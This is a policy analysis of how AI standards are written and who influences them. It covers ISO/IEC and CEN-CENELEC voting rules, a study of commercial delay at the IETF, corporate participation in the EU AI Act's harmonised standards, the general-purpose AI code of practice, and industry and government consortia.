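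A working group of experts writes the draft. National members comment on it, the working group deals with the comments, and the members vote. Under ISO's rules, a standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, has 51 participating members, including China and the United States. If all 51 voted and nobody else did, 13 votes against would block a standard. CEN-CENELEC, the European body, gives larger countries' votes more weight.

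Committees try to reach consensus before they vote. The American National Standards Institute defines consensus as more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity, and requires the committee to consider every objection and try to resolve it. A determined minority can therefore delay a text by raising objections, even if it can't block it.

Company staff do much of the drafting because it takes a lot of time, which their employers pay for. Other experts typically cover their own travel and hotels. An officer of one national AI committee said that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. A large company may also have an internal policy that it can offer as a first draft. Anyone who wants something different then has to argue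 for each change.

In some standards bodies, companies vote directly. The European Commission complained in 2022 that certain multinationals had more votes in ETSI, the European telecommunications body, than the organisations that represent everyone else. Hennessy and Mügge report in *European standardization in flux* that the EU then allowed only national bodies to decide on the standards it requests. The EU also left ETSI out of its request for AI standards.

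### How commercial stakes slowed internet standards

The best figures on commercial pressure come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards that run the internet. Its early members were mostly academics and government researchers. As the internet became a business, the private sector's share of participants rose from about 50% in 1993 to over 80% in 2001. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010; published in the American Economic Review in 2012) examines whether this shift slowed agreement.

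Simcoe began with a model of bargaining in which each committee member has its own design and can improve it over time. In every round, the member with the best design offers it to the others, perhaps with concessions such as a cheap patent licence. If nobody cared whose design won, members would stop once further improvement wasn't worth the wait. But if winning is profitable and concessions are costly, they will hold out for longer, since the next round might favour their own design. This resembles the earlier example in which states A and B both wanted a common test but each preferred its own, but the model also shows how the disagreement causes delay.

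Simcoe measured commercial participation by the percentage of email domains on a committee's mailing list that were .com or .net in the previous year, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. He also measured how many days each document took to go from its first version to its last.

A committee might also be slow because its subject is difficult. To account for this, Simcoe compared standards with documents the IETF publishes without endorsing, such as experiments and advice on using a standard. These documents go through the same review, often in the same committee, but companies have little reason to fight over them. He looked at how the time taken by each kind of document changed as commercial participation rose. The last column of the table multiplies his estimates by 30 because participation rose by about 30 percentage points over the period.

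| Comparison | Extra days per percentage point | Extra days for 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| All standards and unendorsed documents | 7.8 | 234 |
| Only documents with similar characteristics | 6.8 | 204 |
| Only documents from the same committee | 5.4 | 162 |
| Adjusted for documents that may have switched type | 12.3 | 369 |
| Standards alone, with no comparison group | 4.2 | 126 |

Simcoe's main estimate is therefore that commercialisation added about eight months to a process that took around two years on average, with a margin of error from about four months to eleven. The estimate depends a good deal on the comparison group, unendorsed documents. For each one-point rise in commercial participation, standards took about 4.5 days longer and unendorsed documents took 3.3 days less, a difference of 7.8 days. The full difference is the right measure if unendorsed documents sped up because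 commercial committees were handling routine work faster, since standards should then have sped up too. A sceptic about the comparison would prefer the four-month estimate in the last row.

The differences in delay across subjects support Simcoe's explanation. Delays were longest for standards close to the applications that companies were selling, and small or absent for the older, lower layers of the network. Standards with academic or non-profit authors also seem to have taken about five months longer than the comparison predicts. Simcoe suggests that these authors usually worked on only one or two standards, so they had less opportunity to trade a concession on one for a concession on another.

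Simcoe used the presence of company employees as a sign that a technology was commercially valuable, so the study doesn't show that they work more slowly or that a committee could speed up by excluding them. If they left, their companies would still care about the result and might ignore the standard. The study also doesn't show that the delays were harmful. In earlier versions of the paper, Simcoe found that the standards that took longest also attracted more citations, perhaps because they were better or because they were more important to begin with.

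Companies can also have less incentive to follow AI safety rules than internet standards. A company that ignores an internet standard may be unable to connect its product to anyone else's, whereas skipping an expensive safety test can be to its advantage, as laxness was in the earlier game between states A and B. Firms that would have to pay for the tests therefore have more reason to delay a standard, because every month without one saves them money.

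### Which countries and firms gain?

*The New Global Rulers* (2011), by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, examines who benefits when governments leave international rules to private bodies. It argues that firms gain most when their country's system for making standards fits the international one, because they hear about proposals early and can speak through a single national representative. The book also argues that technical skill and a large market aren't enough to secure those gains.

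ISO and the IEC accept one member per country, which suits most European countries because they have long had one central standards organisation. The United States has hundreds of competing organisations and only a weak body to coordinate them. In Büthe and Mattli's surveys, European firms therefore had more success with international product standards than American firms did. American firms did much better in accounting, where American rule-making was already centralised. A firm that loses a dispute over a standard has to redesign its products or change its accounting, while its rivals carry on as before.

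This theory would predict a European advantage in AI standards, but multinationals have found a way around it, because a company with offices in several countries can join the national standards organisation in each. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations in Europe. It also looked at seven international AI standards whose editors were known, and found that six of the editors worked for companies, including two for Microsoft and one for IBM. If the same American firm advises Ireland, France and Germany, we can learn little about whose interests won by counting European countries' votes.

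### The international committee and Europe's objection

Rival firms from rival countries can evidently work together on SC 42's AI standards. At the start of 2025, the committee's chair was a vice-president of Huawei's research arm, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and the chipmaker NVIDIA were among the people running its working groups. In November 2025, SC 42 had 82 AI standards published or in progress, covering vocabulary, engineering, management and ethics, and including work on the robustness of neural networks. According to Fort, international bodies had mostly written about AI in general rather than the safety of the most advanced models.

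Competing firms' employees seem to have found it easier to agree on recommendations than on requirements. An anonymous expert who sits on both SC 42 and its European counterpart told Corporate Europe Observatory that lobbying by technology companies often kept ISO and IEC standards to recommendations, because requirements cost money. This is one person's account, but it fits what happened when Europe tried to use the international texts.

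The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and leaves the details to harmonised standards. A company that follows one of these standards gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume it complies with the matching part of the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN-CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, accuracy, robustness and how to assess compliance. A joint committee, JTC 21, has been writing them.

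Large technology companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, to meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system. A Microsoft employee had edited 42001 and was also editing the European text. But 42001 is about an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act regulates products. The two also define risk differently. The Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but under the international definition a company could have weighed a threat to people's rights against its own opportunities for profit.

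The dispute delayed work on the European standard by more than a year, and the companies largely lost. The European Commission told the EU's ombudsman in February 2026 that it had ruled 42001 unsuitable. JTC 21's experts went through the international text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and changing the rest.

The expert on both committees said that nobody in SC 42 had challenged the definition of risk until JTC 21 had to use it for a law. Many people attend both committees, so a difference in membership can't fully explain the delay. They probably had little reason to object while using the definition was voluntary. The result was awkward for international agreement because SC 42's members had agreed on a text that one of the world's largest markets then couldn't use.

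### How many members work for companies?

CEN-CENELEC doesn't publish a list of JTC 21's members, its code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's employers, and the available counts differ.

| Source | Who was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate Europe Observatory, January 2025 | 143 people identified online, mostly through LinkedIn | 55% from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and think tanks, 9% from civil society |
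| Commission's reply to Corporate Europe Observatory, January 2025 | More than 200 experts, without official statistics | Industry is the majority |
| JTC 21 questionnaire, launched March 2025 | Experts who answered | Over half from civil society, public authorities and academia, or independent |

Consultants could account for much of the disagreement. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 54 people from companies and 24 from consultancies as corporate, and without the consultants the corporate share falls from 55% to 38%. It could have counted a consultant as corporate even if she called herself independent in the questionnaire, and outsiders don't know who her clients are.

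Neither sample is reliable. Consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their membership on LinkedIn, and people who care about diversity are probably more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. Hennessy and Mügge put the committee's membership at over 1,000, so the 143 people may be a small part of it. The total matters less than who writes the drafts and who controls the national votes. In the Dutch mirror committee, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry. In the British one, over half came from industry, and only two of 89 came from civil society.

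Secrecy also prevents anyone from repeating Simcoe's study for AI standards. Simcoe could read the IETF's mailing lists and see where each participant worked. Researchers don't have that information for JTC 21, so they can't find out whether its slowest standards are the ones with the most company employees working on them.

### Why the European standards are late

The Commission wanted the standards in 2025. That October, CEN-CENELEC suspended its normal consensus process for six of the most delayed drafts and gave them to a small drafting group to finish before they returned to the regular working groups. Hennessy and Mügge call this unprecedented. National standards bodies, including the American one, expressed concern. By December, JTC 21 had a new timetable with strict time limits for resolving comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness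 Newsletter* (2025).

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that this date was unrealistic for many businesses because standards and guidance were unfinished. The EU moved it to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The first harmonised standard took about three and a half years from the Commission's request. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission has now recognised EN 18286, which covers quality management, the subject on which the companies had promoted 42001.

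Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected companies of deliberately delaying the work to keep it at the international level. They may be right, but in Simcoe's model, delay arises without any such plan if each firm holds out for a text close to its own practice. The delay also had other causes. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of detail and how they fitted together. Few committees have had to turn fundamental rights into technical requirements before, and a disagreement about how much bias to tolerate would take time even without commercial interests.

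### Corporate capture or necessary expertise?

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that companies have captured the process, turning public rules to their own advantage. Its most striking evidence is one expert's recollection that people from seven countries supported the same view, which looked like consensus until it turned out that they all had the same manager. Microsoft also hosted a JTC 21 plenary in Dublin in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored one in Turin that November. The head of a national delegation must present the position agreed at home, so a Microsoft employee who leads one can't simply vote for Microsoft's position, but has probably helped to form the national one.

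The Commission replies that the work needs people with a high level of technical expertise, and that private companies will be the standards' main users. Even Natalia Giorgi of the trade union confederation, who objects to letting private organisations decide about rights, sees some advantage in leaving technical details out of the law. A standard written without the companies might require a test that nobody can run. A Commission official told Hennessy and Mügge that people win arguments in these committees by knowing the substance, not through political pressure.

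This reply is convincing about methods but much less so about limits. An engineer at a recruitment software company may know better than anyone how to measure whether its system rejects women more often than men. But that doesn't give her special authority to decide how large a difference the law should allow, and her employer would prefer a looser limit. The AI Act often leaves such questions open. For example, it requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable", and the committee members have to interpret that word.

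Public oversight seems to be a better protection than balanced membership. The four organisations that the EU funds to represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment can speak in JTC 21 but not vote. Seven Commission officials follow the work without voting, but the Commission decides whether a standard will count under the law. It usually has outside consultants assess standards but has kept the assessment in-house for AI. The dispute over 42001 shows that the Commission can use this power to defeat a text with strong corporate support.

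Outsiders find it harder to check what goes on. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the secrecy in 2025. The ombudsman closed the case in November 2026 without finding maladministration by the Commission (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026), but she still wanted the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

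Company funding also makes it harder to tell whether an epistemic community exists. The same people appear in both SC 42 and JTC 21, as Haas would expect of such a community. But attending both is expensive, so this overlap may exist because the same employers keep paying.

### The code for general-purpose models

For the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, the EU instead asked independent experts to write the code of practice, since formal standards were still years away. Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. Yoshua Bengio was one of the chairs. Developers commented on drafts and had workshops with the chairs that other participants couldn't attend.

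Company staff therefore didn't control the text, but they pressed hard for changes. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) describes a Corporate Europe Observatory report that accused large technology companies of getting the code weakened. The US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to object. The final code came out in July 2025, less than a year after drafting began. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

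The first draft's list of systemic risks included large-scale discrimination. The final code requires developers of the most capable models to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Two explanations fit this change equally well. Companies may have wanted a shorter list, but the list also matches the concerns of the AI safety community, to which Bengio and several other chairs have close ties. A company that only wanted an easy test would be unlikely to choose loss of control, so the experts probably had real influence on what stayed in.

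The code took much less time than the first harmonised standard. It didn't need the consent of dozens of national bodies, and developers could decline to sign it, so the comparison doesn't prove that independent chairs are faster. Developers who sign must still make many of the detailed testing choices themselves.

### Industry's own forum and the American consortium

Developers make some of those choices among themselves before any standards body sees them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes technical reports on safety practices, including how to test for dangerous capabilities, and helps its members exchange information about threats. This lets rival testers compare methods without revealing everything to the public, but only companies can be members. If members settle on a common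 practice, they can later present it to a standards committee as what the industry already does, and a small developer or a campaigner will find it hard to propose anything stricter.

NIST's consortium is much larger, having grown from about 200 members in 2024, including companies and universities, to about 280. In 2026 NIST removed "safety" from its name and organised its work into six groups, covering subjects such as testing, measurement science, and chemical and biological security. It offered new places to qualified organisations on a first-come, first-served basis, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. This admission rule is simple, but it does nothing to balance companies against other members. FedScoop also points out that NIST hadn't published records of the consortium's meetings or achievements, so it is hard to tell what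 members have contributed.

NIST's "zero drafts" may do more to change who has influence, because a committee that receives one starts with a government agency's text instead of a company's internal policy. Company staff can still revise the draft like any other proposal. The committee's members will decide how much of it to keep, since the United States leaves formal standards to an industry-led process and NIST can't insist on its version.

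### Three ways for AI institutes to take part

In 2024, Fort proposed three models for how AI institutes could contribute to standards. She rated each for speed, technical expertise and legitimacy, meaning whether the affected countries and groups would accept the result.

| Model | Fort's ratings | What Fort thought it suited | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes from the United States and its partners write standards together | Fast, expert, low legitimacy | Tests and safety thresholds | The Network published voluntary guidance on tests, without thresholds |
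| The United States and China negotiate, perhaps with others | Medium speed and legitimacy, expert | Management rules, such as plans for responding to incidents | The two governments agreed on a channel for warnings about incidents |
| Institutes advise their national bodies in SC 42 | Slow, high legitimacy, low expertise | Vocabulary and rules that let systems work together | SC 42 grew from 39 participating members to 51 |

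Fort was right that the institutes could work quickly together. The Network published guidance about two years after its launch, while the first European standard took three and a half. But she expected that countries with similar values could agree on safety thresholds, and they have avoided the subject. Her example for the United States and China, incident response, was a good guess, though diplomats rather than testers seem to have led the talks.

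Fort gave the institutes their smallest role in SC 42, because each country already has a representative there and an institute could only advise that representative or nominate an expert. She thought this advice could help prevent capture, since most national standards organisations know little about AI and depend on whoever volunteers. The EU has gone further than she proposed. Officials from its AI Office, which does similar work to an AI institute, advise JTC 21 and then help decide whether its standards are good enough, a power no government has over SC 42.

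Fort also suggested that the institutes could write standards among themselves and then submit them to SC 42. If the Network did this with its guidance on testing, government testers would have the advantage of writing the first draft. Company employees would then revise it, and China, which has no say in the Network, would have a vote.
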